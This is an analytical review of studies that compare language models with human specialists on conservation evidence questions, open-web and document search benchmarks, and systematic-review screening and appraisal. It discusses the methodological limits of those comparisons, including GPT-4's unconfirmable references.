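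Every model received the same pages from a given search, so differences between their open-book scores come from recall and reading comprehension. GPT-4o scored 7 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B closed-book and 10 points higher with hybrid search. The smaller model was more easily distracted, losing 4.3 points when an irrelevant page was added to the right one, while GPT-4o lost only 0.9.

When hybrid search missed the right page, the wrong pages seem to have done little to lower GPT-4o's accuracy overall. GPT-4o answered 94.4% of questions correctly when given the right page and a distracting one. If it did equally well whenever the search found the right page, then by a rough calculation its score of 90.2% with hybrid search across all questions implies that it answered about 69% correctly when the search failed, which is almost exactly its closed-book score.

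By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 50% when the search failed, 12 points below its closed-book score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47%, 19 points below its closed-book score. These models may have relied too much on pages that didn't contain the answer, which is the loss that l represents in the accounting formula. The questions on which the search failed may also have been harder than average, but that alone wouldn't explain why GPT-4o didn't show the same drop.

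Models were especially accurate on natural pest control and on wildlife around artificial marine structures, but did badly on reptiles, invasive freshwater species, and butterflies and moths. Christie notes in *AI Assistants to Transform Conservation* that these differences followed no obvious pattern by species group or habitat. A conservationist therefore couldn't easily guess which topics a model could answer accurately from memory.

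### From a clear deficit to a tie

On the 45 checked questions, the specialists averaged 94.8%. Three of the models scored slightly higher with hybrid search.

| | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 of 45 | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44 of 45 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43 of 45 | 95.6% |
| Specialists, average | 42.7 of 45 | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x22B | 42 of 45 each | 93.3% |
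| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 of 45 each | 91.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40 of 45 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 of 45 | 86.7% |

To test these differences, Iyer and colleagues compared each model's answer to each question with that of a randomly chosen specialist, and repeated the comparison a million times. GPT-4o was 1.3 questions ahead on average, with a 95% interval from 0 to 3, which they did not count as a significant lead. Only Llama 3.1 8B was significantly worse than the specialists, by 3.7 questions. This method varies the specialists but always uses the same 45 questions, so it understates how much the results might change with other questions.

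GPT-4o's closed-book score of 69.8% and the specialists' 94.8% come from different sets of questions, so they are not directly comparable. On the same 1,867 questions, GPT-4o scored 20.4 points lower without the database than with it. A reader could easily conclude that the drop was 28 points, because Grimwood and Christie report closed-book scores from the large set alongside hybrid-search scores from the small one.

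The article gives closed-book scores for the large set in its main text and those for the 45 questions in a supplementary table. Its other results allow a rough estimate of GPT-4o's closed-book score on questions comparable to the 45. With the oracle page, GPT-4o got 95.3% of the large set and all 45 of the checked questions right. The human check therefore seems to have removed the kind of question that GPT-4o couldn't answer even with the source. If the model also got all such questions wrong from memory, its closed-book score on the rest of the large set would be about 73%.

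A more generous estimate uses the hybrid-search results, where GPT-4o scored 7.6 points higher on the checked questions than on the large set. The same improvement closed-book would bring it to about 77%. On these estimates, GPT-4o would have answered 33 to 35 of the 45 questions correctly from memory, but it needed about 43 to match the specialists. The capability gap is therefore probably closer to −20 points than to −25 when only the specialists have sources, and it is +3 points when both have them.

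On PubHealthBench, by contrast, several models working from memory beat people who could search. The conservation specialists were searching a database they knew extremely well, which explains some of the difference. The models also seem to have learned less about conservation than about public health. Excluding refusals, GPT-4o got 91.8% of the seven-option public health questions right, but only 69.8% of the four-option conservation questions. Public health guidance probably appears in many more places online than the findings of a few studies on reptile conservation.

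A reader might judge these models unfit for conservation work from the closed-book scores alone, or expert from the hybrid-search scores alone. Christie draws a practical conclusion from this contrast: "Simply plugging a question into a general chatbot is not the way" (quoted by the University of Cambridge, 2025). The closed-book scores support this for a chatbot without search, but many chatbots can now search the web, and the Conservation Evidence pages are free to read online. None of the six conditions tested a model that had to find those pages on the open web. Such a model could score anywhere between the closed-book and oracle results, or below both if it found misleading pages.

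Another conservation test produced a similar reversal. The International Union for Conservation of Nature maintains the Red List, which classifies species by extinction risk, and has an exam for the people who assess them. *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* (2025), a set of informal project notes, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 86% when it used a Sonnet model and had the official guidelines. Without the guidelines, the average fell to 59%, below the 75% pass mark. A smaller model, Haiku, scored 61% with the guidelines, so the guidelines alone weren't enough to pass.

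That comparison is with a pass mark, which is the minimum acceptable score and doesn't show how qualified assessors perform. The 86% also came after some adjustments to the model's instructions. If the developer made them after seeing results on the same exams, the score may somewhat overstate the model's ability.

### What the specialists knew from memory

Iyer and colleagues never tested the specialists closed-book, so two of the four possible comparisons are missing. The table's figure for GPT-4o without sources is the estimate given above.

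| | GPT-4o without sources | GPT-4o with hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists without sources | not tested | not tested |
| Specialists with the database | GPT-4o about 20 points behind | GPT-4o 3 points ahead |

The study therefore can't show whether the models or the specialists would score higher from memory. Its published results are consistent with the specialists scoring either 60% or 85% without the database. At 60%, they would have scored below GPT-4o, and the database would have added about 35 points to their score, far more than it added to the model's. At 85%, they would have outscored GPT-4o and gained only about 10 points from looking things up.

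Either is plausible. The specialists had helped compile the database and might remember a lot of it. But it has 2,250 actions with evidence, and someone who has spent years on bird studies may know little about peatland.

The specialists took a median of 139.5 seconds per question, possibly because they had to look up most of the answers. But the survey also asked for a link to the source, so they had to find the page even when they already knew the answer.

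Even the models' closed-book scores are hard to interpret as measures of knowledge. If GPT-4o guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, its score of 69.8% means it knew about 60% of the answers. It may have known fewer, because a model can often rule out an implausible option without knowing anything about the study behind the question. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the models had seen relevant conservation literature in training, possibly including the database itself. Giving the same questions to educated people with no conservation training would show how many they can answer by common sense.

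A closed-book round for the specialists would have taken fairly little extra work. They could have answered the 45 questions from memory before opening the database, as the physicians in McDuff's experiment did with their diagnoses.

### How much the tie can prove

Each of the 45 questions is worth 2.2 percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the average specialist is one or two questions. The best specialist also got 44 right. Such a small test can easily miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't prove that the model and the specialists are equally good.

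The ranking of the models is unreliable for the same reason. With hybrid search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished one question ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro on the checked questions but four points behind it on the 1,867 questions.

The test also has a ceiling effect. The specialists' average was only 5.2 points below the maximum, so the test could show that a model was much worse than the specialists but not that it was much better. Harder questions would leave more room, but the single-page format makes them difficult to write because the answer is usually plain once a reader has the right page. For example, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B got every checked question right in the oracle condition.

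The specialists linked to the right page for 87.8% of the questions, and hybrid search found it for 88.9%, but the comparison is uneven because each specialist gave one link while the search returned two pages. On the large set, the researchers counted the search as successful if either page was right. The right page came first in only 78.2% of those successes, so the search's first choice was right for about 65% of the questions in that set. If the researchers scored the checked questions the same way, the search had two chances to find each page, compared with one for the specialists.

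Both the specialists and the models chose the right answer more often than they identified the right source. Iyer and colleagues attribute this to overlap between pages, since a page on a related action may contain the same finding. A specialist who linked to such a page would have lost the point for the source despite having read good evidence. Both groups probably also got some answers right from memory or by guessing.

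The questions may also have made searching unusually easy. Claude wrote each one from the text of a single page, so the wording probably resembled that page more closely than a practitioner's question would. A site manager might ask how to stop newts dying on a road without knowing the database's term for the relevant action. The specialists would probably handle such a question better than keyword search would, because they know how the database organises its topics. Writing the questions gave Claude no obvious advantage, as it came eighth of the ten models on the large set with hybrid search.

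Iyer and colleagues describe these six specialists as an extremely high standard, because ordinary conservation professionals know the database less well and would probably take longer and make more mistakes. That makes the tie more impressive in one respect. The models answered almost instantly, although that timing excludes the search, which the software had already completed. But knowing how to find a page in this database is only one part of conservation expertise, and the test didn't ask the specialists to judge whether a result from one country would hold in another or whether an action was worth its cost.

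All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Iyer and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 679 of the questions. It did notably worse than all ten even with the oracle page, so models had become better at reading over about two years. GPT-4o was within five points of a perfect oracle score, so better reading would now add little, and better search would add more. The two-page limit matters less for models that can take in much longer texts, and the researchers suggest testing how accuracy changes as a model receives more pages.

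The database has had more than a million users, and their questions are likely to be much more complex than multiple-choice questions about one action. ai@cam's *Conservation Co-pilot*, a Cambridge project that builds on this kind of evaluation, is developing a chat interface that will retrieve evidence from the database and summarise it in its own words. The interface will have to draw on several pages and report their findings faithfully, with no options to choose from. Iyer and colleagues expect models to do worse at this than on the exam, but don't know by how much.

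## Search and document tasks with sources on both sides

The models that tied with conservation specialists were searching a single well-organised database, where one page usually held the answer. Several studies from 2026 also asked questions with checkable answers, but people and models had the harder job of finding them on the open web, in thousands of files or in raw sensor data. People did much better than the models on some of these tests and much worse on others.

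### Three tests that people won

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested how well models answer questions about public services. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 4,097 questions from government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. One question asks how to get a criminal history check in Australia. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every correct option and no others.

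For the human baseline, five volunteers answered the same 150 questions with unrestricted use of search engines and no time limit. They averaged 139 right answers (92.67%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models, got 116 (77.33%). The models could also search the web, but only in three rounds and with at most ten pages per question. AI-written summaries in the search results may have helped the volunteers.

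*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the web with archives of workplace documents. Its 362 questions cover 9,664 files in eight fields, including law, finance and health care. Every answer is a number that the test-taker must work out from several files. For one question, the test-taker must divide a growth rate from a Japanese housing survey by a change in average English house values, with only hints about which tables to use.

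Graduate researchers attempted 40 of these questions, using only the files for the relevant field and the same text-search tool that the models had. They got 33 right (82.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, again the best model, got 24 (60.0%). With so few questions, the 22.5-point lead has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the researchers were probably ahead, but the size of their lead is very uncertain.

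The third test, *FactoryBench* (2026), has no search step. Each question comes with a few seconds of sensor readings from a robot arm. Level 1 questions cover the robot's normal state, Level 2 questions cover faults and their effects, and Level 3 questions cover what would have happened if something had gone differently. One robotics expert spent two working days on 60 questions, including time spent writing Python tools to analyse the readings. The models received the same readings but had no tools.

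| | Expert | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mistral Large 3 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (13 questions) | 0.962 | 0.712 | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.519 | 0.481 |
| Level 2 (37 questions) | 0.980 | 0.662 | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.385 | 0.351 |
| Level 3 (10 questions) | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.675 |
| All 60 questions | 0.917 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

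A perfect score is 1, and some questions give partial credit. Each model's overall score is the average of its level scores, weighted by the number of questions at each level. Random guessing earns between 0.25 and 0.5 on most answer formats, so four of the five models may have done little better than chance on Level 2.

DeepSeek V3.2 outscored the expert on Level 3, but only by the equivalent of half a question. *FactoryBench* attributes the expert's lower score to a lack of good tools for predicting events that never happened.

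None of these comparisons includes newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the people's leads over those models may be smaller or gone.

### Why the models fell short

In CIVI, the models missed questions mainly because they didn't reach the right page. Liu and colleagues reran each model on the questions it had missed, with search turned off and the right page supplied. Each model failed fewer than 5% of them. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had also kept all its earlier right answers, it would have scored about 99% in this oracle condition, higher than the volunteers scored with search.

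Averaged across the ten models, the model hadn't searched in 34.5% of failures. In another 37.6%, it had searched but hadn't retrieved the right page. In about a quarter, it had retrieved the right page and still answered wrongly, although it could answer correctly when given only that page.

Misreadings were rare but could be strange. GPT-5.4 had the page on Australia's child care subsidy and correctly quoted the rule that a secondary-school child who needs supervision must be 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. It then chose the option for children aged 13 to 18 who need supervision.

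Gemini 3.1 Pro searched on 62.4% of the questions. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it would have scored about 73% without search, so its access gain was about 5 points. To match the volunteers, it would have had to correct nearly three quarters of the answers it got wrong from memory, but its net gain was equal to about a fifth of them. Mistral Large 3 scored 32% without search and gained 23 points with it. Gemini 3 Flash, which searched on 13.5% of the questions, scored about 4 points lower with search available than without it.

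Searching on every question wouldn't be enough, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on at least 99% of the questions and scored 63%. The volunteers probably looked up nearly everything too, since few people know another country's benefit rules, but they more often got the right answer from their searches.

Reading was a bigger problem in AGORA. Models often skipped a document they needed, took the wrong value from the right document or ignored part of the question. GPT-5.5's most common problem was running out of time, steps or space for text, which contributed to its failures on about a quarter of the 362 questions. It had an hour and 200 steps per question, while Guo and colleagues report no time limit for the people.

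Some of the gap in AGORA also comes from the software that connects a model to the files. On a set of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 55% with the basic software used in the main test and 68% with a more elaborate package called OpenHands. That experiment did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the people's lead over the best combination of model and software is unknown. The size of the archive also matters. When Guo and colleagues put the files from all eight fields into one unlabelled folder, GPT-5.5's score with the basic software fell to 38%. People might also have struggled with that folder, but none tried it.

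The expert's tools may explain the gap in FactoryBench. To check whether tools would help a model, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a place to run code, a forecasting program, signal statistics and the robot manuals. On 525 questions, it scored 2.9 points lower with the tools than without them, a difference that could be due to chance. It gained about 10 points on Level 1, where running code was useful, and lost about 10 on Level 3, where it often copied poor estimates from the forecasting program. The expert had the advantage of choosing which tools to build and when to trust them. But the test used a single, deliberately simple system with at most eight tool calls per question, and a newer model might use the same tools much better.

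### A test that people lost

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BROWSECOMP*, wanted questions about Korea that are hard to answer by searching but easy to check. One asks for a song with a five-character title that is the fourth track on a 2025 album and repeats the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. Those details leave very little to type into a search engine, but someone who knows the song can confirm it in a minute.

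Four native Korean speakers shared 60 of the questions, with one attempt and up to 30 minutes per question. They could use search engines but not language models. Half of the questions came from the Verified set, which people wrote, and half from the Synthetic set, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote.

| | People | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, Verified (30 questions) | 1 | 15 |
| Right, Synthetic (30 questions) | 8 | 11 |
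| Right, all 60 questions | 9 (15%) | 26 (43.33%) |
| Wrong answer | 7 | 24 |
| No answer | 44 | 10 |

The model's lead on the Verified half is far too large to be chance, but its three-question lead on the Synthetic half could easily be.

The people scored low mostly because they left 44 questions unanswered after searching for the full half hour on each. When they did answer, they were right 9 times out of 16, about as often as GPT-5.5, which was right 26 times out of 50.

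GPT-5.5 was limited to ten search calls per question, which a person can easily run in half an hour. The model may have used better queries, processed the results faster or been able to name some of the candidates without searching. Lee and colleagues did not test it on these questions without search, so its gain from search access is unknown.

Too little searching doesn't seem to explain the models' failures either. GPT-5.5 made more search calls on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. Doubling the limit to 20 calls changed the scores of two other models by −1 and +4 points. In many of the failures, the models found relevant evidence but then lost track of a condition in the question or settled on a candidate too early.

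### Time limits and hidden evidence

The 30-minute limit may not explain people's low score on K-BrowseComp. CIVI's volunteers had no time limit, but the robotics expert had only about 16 minutes per question, assuming eight-hour days and including the time spent writing tools.

| Test | Time for people | Where the evidence was | Best model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVI | Unlimited | A government web page | −15.3 points |
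| AGORA | No limit reported | Several files in a known collection | −22.5 points |
| FactoryBench | Two days for 60 questions | In the readings supplied | −30 points |
| K-BrowseComp | 30 minutes per question | Anywhere on the public web | +28.3 points |

*Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) set a tighter limit, giving domain experts 15 minutes to find a web page from three vague clues. The experts succeeded on about 81% of 84 queries, taking between five and seven minutes on average. Six AI systems with search, including GPT-4o, all scored below 35% on the full set of 663 queries, though much stronger models have since replaced them.

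People can also fail when they have hours to search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test on BrowseComp, the English-language benchmark that inspired K-BrowseComp. People had to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question, and they solved 30% of the questions. Lee and colleagues cite a score of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp. The two scores may not cover the same questions, and the model may have already known some of the answers, but a longer time limit wouldn't be enough to close a gap that large.

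How hard the evidence is to find seems to matter more. A CIVI volunteer can usually tell which government's website to search, and AGORA's researchers had the right collection open from the start. They could spend most of their time reading and checking. On K-BrowseComp, a person can search for the full half hour without opening a useful page. In that case, f in the accounting formula is close to zero, so careful reading hardly helps.

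Models can also check possible answers much faster than people. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) compares AI agents with experts' past results in a timed contest to find scenes in a video collection. Each of three agent runs solved nine of 11 tasks. On eight of the nine tasks that both agents and experts solved, at least one agent run was faster than the fastest expert. In another type of task, an agent could inspect more than 300 scenes in five minutes, though some runs submitted more than ten wrong scenes.

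People do better than models on some difficult web searches. On the image-based questions in *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), people with a browser scored 68.03% and GPT-5.2-Thinking with tools scored 39.13%. That model is older than GPT-5.5, which may partly explain why the result differs from K-BrowseComp's.

People may also make better use of extra time when they can look up the evidence. In *MERRIN* (2026), five undergraduates answered questions that required finding and combining text, images and other material from the web. They averaged 2.9 searches per question, compared with 9.1 for an AI agent, and a larger share of the pages they opened was useful. Extra time helped them solve harder questions, while agents gained very little from it.

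### Questions that models had already failed

Researchers can also affect the result by keeping only questions that models get wrong. Lee and colleagues kept a Synthetic question only if GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both failed to answer it with web search. This probably lowered GPT-5.5's score too, because models tend to share weaknesses. They did not also select for questions that people found hard. This difference would help explain why GPT-5.5's lead was so much smaller on this half.

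But the two halves also contain different kinds of question. Claude wrote each Synthetic question by starting from a single web page and working back to a question, and on 59 of the 100 in the full set, models went wrong by misreading a table, list or similar source. Careful reading therefore matters more on the Synthetic half, and the people might have done better there even without the filter. The researchers could have separated the effect of the filter from the effect of question type by giving people some of the Synthetic questions that the filter rejected.

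AGORA used a milder filter. Guo and colleagues dropped questions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer without the files, then those that all three of their screening models could answer with the files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not one of the three, correctly answered 92% of a sample of the questions dropped at the second step and 59% of those that remained. The people would probably have found the dropped questions easier too, but they didn't attempt them. The people's lead might be much smaller than 22.5 points on an unfiltered set of office questions.

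This kind of filter can't explain the human lead on CIVI, because the researchers checked the questions for quality but did not select ones that were hard for models.

### Few of the people were specialists

Only the robotics expert was clearly a specialist in the subject of the questions. CIVI's unpaid volunteers came from the researchers' own networks. Guo and colleagues describe their graduate researchers as "not certified professionals". They made sure that nobody answered a question they had helped write, which suggests that some participants already knew the style of the test. K-BrowseComp's participants were native Korean speakers, but not necessarily experts on Korean pop music, baseball or poetry.

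If non-specialists beat a model, specialists working under the same conditions would probably beat it too. An experienced benefits adviser should do at least as well as the average CIVI volunteer on questions about benefits, so the adviser's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably be larger than the volunteers' lead.

The same reasoning doesn't work when the non-specialists lose. A music journalist might recognise the song in the K-BrowseComp question straight away, and a librarian might know of a lyrics database that the four participants never tried, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that it searches better than experts. A fair test would match each question to someone who knows the field, and would probably include professional searchers as a separate group.

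Guo and colleagues argue from people's success on AGORA that its questions require careful navigation and arithmetic rather than specialist knowledge. The human score of 82.5% is therefore a reasonable baseline for patient office work, but it is little help in judging how a model compares with a lawyer or an accountant on questions of professional judgement.

FactoryBench tested the right kind of expert but only one, so its result can't show how much experts differ. The researchers also lost the expert's individual answers before publishing them, so nobody can check the 11 questions on which the expert didn't get full marks. They have since published worked solutions to 102 questions, and an independent solver reached the same answer on 19 of the 20 rechecked. This is good evidence that the questions have answers, but it doesn't provide a second human score.

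## Finding, appraising and combining studies

Each question in those search tests had one agreed answer, which many professional questions lack. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, used language models on two reviews of liver disease. One was about the drug carvedilol in people with compensated cirrhosis, whose livers are scarred but still working. The answer to a question like that depends on a set of trials that may differ in size, quality and result, so a single page isn't enough to answer it.

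Evidence synthesis needs a search that misses very little, because trials with disappointing results are often harder to find, and leaving them out makes a treatment look better than it is. Reviewers then have to give strong studies more weight than weak ones and explain why some studies disagree.

### Experts as baseline and answer key

People can't do the full task closed-book. A liver specialist may remember whether carvedilol works, but can't search three databases from memory or show that no trial is missing. In several studies, models had to answer such questions without sources, but this mostly tests whether they remember conclusions others have already reached. Because the experts have no closed-book score, nobody can calculate their access gain.

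The answer key is a bigger problem. In evidence synthesis, the best available answer is usually one that experts wrote, so researchers mark the model against the experts' work. The experts then score 100% by definition, and the model can at best tie with them. A chemistry exam avoids this problem because examiners fix the correct answers before the chemists sit it.

Suppose 100 relevant studies exist and a review team finds 85 of them. A model finds 90, including 78 on the team's list and 12 the team missed. If that list is the answer key, the model scores 92% and the team 100%, although the model found more. The 12 extra studies count as mistakes unless someone reads them.

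Claims of expert-level synthesis can rest on three different measures. Agreement is how closely a model's output matches what experts produced. It is hard to interpret without a second expert who has done the same work separately, because two experts rarely produce the same answer. Preference is how often graders choose the model's answer over an expert's. Correctness needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, such as whether a cited paper exists.

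### Finding and organising studies

*Can Deep Research Agents Retrieve and Organize?* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses published surveys of language model research as the answer key. Its benchmark, TaxoBench, contains 72 highly cited surveys, each sorting its papers into a tree of topics and subtopics. The average tree holds 53 papers in 14 categories. Seven research agents, which search the web and write reports, received only each survey's topic and had to find the papers and build a tree.

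| Agent | Survey's papers that the agent found | Agent's papers that were in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% |

For a survey of average size, o3's scores correspond to a list of about 38 papers, 11 of them also in the survey.

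How poor this result is depends on how well a second team of experts would do, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. Survey authors choose papers partly by taste, and the agent is marked down for choosing a good paper that the survey left out. The surveys also took months of reading. Even so, a second team would very probably find more than a fifth of a survey's papers, since many of them must be standard works in the field.

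In another test, 12 models received the exact papers from each survey and only had to organise them. Zhang and colleagues scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the model and the survey agree, across all pairs of papers, on whether the two belong together. Random grouping scores about 0% and a perfect match 100%. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best score was 31.24%.

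On a measure of how closely the headings above each paper resembled the survey's, all of the models scored between 28% and 29%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models share a weakness in building hierarchies. But when a dozen different models get nearly the same score, the answer key may be what limits them. There are many sensible ways to sort 53 papers, and the researchers don't assume that a survey's tree is the only good one. If a second group of experts also scored about 30%, the models would be no worse than experts at this part of the task.

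Models do far better at selecting studies when reviewers write down in advance what counts as relevant. One example comes from conservation, where models had matched specialists on multiple-choice questions about an evidence database. *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (2025) describes a pipeline that takes in documents from academic publishers, screens them in several stages against detailed criteria and extracts data from those that pass. The pipeline found 97% of the studies in an earlier large manual review, as well as a significant number of relevant studies that the review lacked.

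The 97% is the share of the earlier reviewers' studies that the pipeline also found, and the extra studies show that the reviewers' list was incomplete. If those extra studies outnumber the 3% that the pipeline missed, the pipeline found a larger number of relevant studies than the reviewers did. Recall doesn't measure how many irrelevant documents got through, and someone has to read those. Evidence TAP's *What we're building*, the project's own description, says that every output can be traced to its source, which should make the checking easier.

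The pipeline had an easier job than the TaxoBench agents in one important way, because it could test each document against written criteria, whereas the agents had to guess which papers the survey writers would consider important. The two results therefore don't conflict.

### Which human decision counts as right

Medical reviewers normally screen papers in two steps. They first read titles and abstracts and keep anything that might qualify, then read the full text of those papers and reject most of them. A model's score can depend heavily on which step's decisions are used as the answer key.

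*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes GPT-4o screening titles and abstracts for a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. After the researchers refined its instructions on 1,045 records, GPT-4o screened another 11,939 records and two later updates. It kept every study that ended up in the review, and between 58% and 100% of the records that people had kept at the title-and-abstract step, depending on the batch.

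GPT-4o was perfect by the first standard, but by the second it sometimes disagreed with the reviewers on two in five records. The first standard matters more to the finished review, because a record that reviewers keep and later reject adds nothing to it. However, both standards favour the human reviewers. If they had wrongly excluded a relevant abstract, that study could not have reached the final list, and GPT-4o would have got no credit for keeping it.

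Results also vary between models and reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers five reviews with between 20 and 70 eligible studies each. On titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. In a review with 20 eligible studies, finding 90% means missing two trials. Missing them may not matter if they are small and agree with the rest, but it could reverse the conclusion if one of them is the largest trial.

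*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends that reviewers decide beforehand how much lost evidence they will accept and escalate if a model exceeds that limit. According to Swab, as of July 2025 the guidance from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, did not recommend screening tools that eliminate records automatically, because the rules for deciding when to stop screening still needed validation.

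*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) points out that two runs of the same model can have similar overall recall but keep different records. It cites an early GPT-4 screening tool that agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The comparison with a second human reviewer is often missing for newer models, so a model's 95% agreement could be higher or lower than a second reviewer's.

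### Reading and judging the same papers

Once the papers have been found, experts and models can work from the same text. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, gave seven experts and four models 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The experts included specialists in cancer, infectious diseases and virology. Three of them read each paper and filled in a long questionnaire about its reliability, its limitations and whether it met various criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. This typically took over two hours per paper. The models answered the same questionnaire in November 2025.

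Most of these questions had no answer key, so the researchers tested whether a model behaved like a fourth expert. For each multiple-choice question, they calculated the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer. If two experts chose "fulfilled" and the third chose "uncertain", one of the three pairs matched, for a score of 0.33. Adding a model that chose "fulfilled" would give three matches out of six pairs and raise the score to 0.5. A model that chose "uncertain" would leave the score at 0.33, and any other answer would lower it to 0.17.

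Over all question types, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano left the experts' agreement essentially unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it significantly, mostly because they scored papers too high. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. The two Gemini models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on the cancer criteria, although such a correlation can't show that most of those criteria are met. The experts' scores across the 24 papers were mostly between 0 and 4. A synthesis based on Gemini's ratings would have made the evidence that the virus causes breast cancer look much stronger.

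GPT-5's result supports a claim of expert-level agreement, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Half of the six pairs contain only experts, so a model that disagrees with everyone has a diluted effect on the average. With only 24 papers, the test could also miss a real difference.

The experts also agreed less than the headline figure of 92% suggests. That figure is the share of multiple-choice questions on which at least two of the three gave the same answer, and three people choosing at random from four options would reach 62.5%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. Kokkas and colleagues argue that alpha is misleading with so few raters, and all three experts did agree on most questions. Still, a model's answers are harder to tell apart from the experts' when the experts sometimes disagree.

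### What the models left out

The researchers also compared 75 of each model's written answers with a single answer combining all three experts' responses. The table shows how many answers had each kind of difference, followed by the results of a separate search for contradictions within the papers.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out something the experts included | 67 | 66 | 68 | 64 |
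| Added something true from the paper | 62 | 62 | 51 | 62 |
| Invented or misread something | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Known contradictions found in full papers (of 13) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Known contradictions found in isolated sections (of 13) | 12 | 9 | not completed | 11 |

Around 90% of the models' answers omitted something, but most of the omissions were minor. Any single expert would probably also have left out something that one of the other two mentioned. Kokkas and colleagues didn't count the experts' omissions in the same way, so there is no human baseline for the models' rate.

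The omissions about methods were more serious. Models often did not mention a study's sample size, and they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. They tended to list the same few limitations for paper after paper. A model can therefore give a paper the same overall rating as an expert without identifying the flaw that worried the expert.

The models' clearest weakness was in finding contradictions. One clinician-scientist in training had found 13 in the papers, and no model found more than one of these when given the full text. When the researchers supplied only the relevant section, much like an oracle condition, GPT-5 found 12. The papers were short enough for the models to process whole, so the models seem to overlook details in long texts, though the isolated sections also gave them a strong hint about where to look.

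But the human list was incomplete. GPT-5 found five contradictions in the full papers that the person had missed, though it also reported two that weren't real. Combining the two lists gives at least 18 contradictions, of which the person found 13 and GPT-5 found six. The person's lead is still large, but much smaller than the 13 to one counted from the human list alone.

Keys made by one reader may often have this problem. In *SciDaSynth*'s user study, individual researchers extracted data from scientific papers with less than 90% accuracy, both with and without an AI tool, even though the questions were simple. A model that disagrees with a single reader on one item in ten might therefore be making no more errors than the reader.

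### Answering requests for evidence

Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center can send clinical questions to its librarians, who search the literature and summarise the evidence for them. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests for evidence*, put 216 of these questions to GPT-4 in spring 2024. GPT-4 answered without search, while the librarians had used the centre's journal collection, free online sources and articles ordered from elsewhere.

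Pairs of librarians first identified the critical elements of each original summary. For a question about treating low blood sodium, one element was that guidelines recommended restricting fluids. An answer counted as correct if it contained all the critical elements, partially correct if it contained some, and incorrect if it contained none. Of GPT-4's answers, 83.3% were correct, 16.2% were partially correct, and one was incorrect.

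This score measures GPT-4's agreement with the librarians' main conclusions, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 could do most of a librarian's work from memory. Nobody checked the other facts that GPT-4 added, so an answer with every critical element and one dangerous mistake would still have counted as correct. The researchers also left out questions for which the librarians had found no answer in the literature. Those questions would have usefully tested whether GPT-4 admits that evidence is missing, since a model working from memory may well make something up instead.

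Blasingame and colleagues looked for all 162 references that GPT-4 gave for 66 of the questions, and could confirm only 60 (37%) as real. The prompt hadn't asked for references. GPT-4 had apparently learned many of the conclusions without reliably learning which studies they came from. A doctor could still use the answer as a starting point, but would have to repeat the librarian's search to find out what it was based on.

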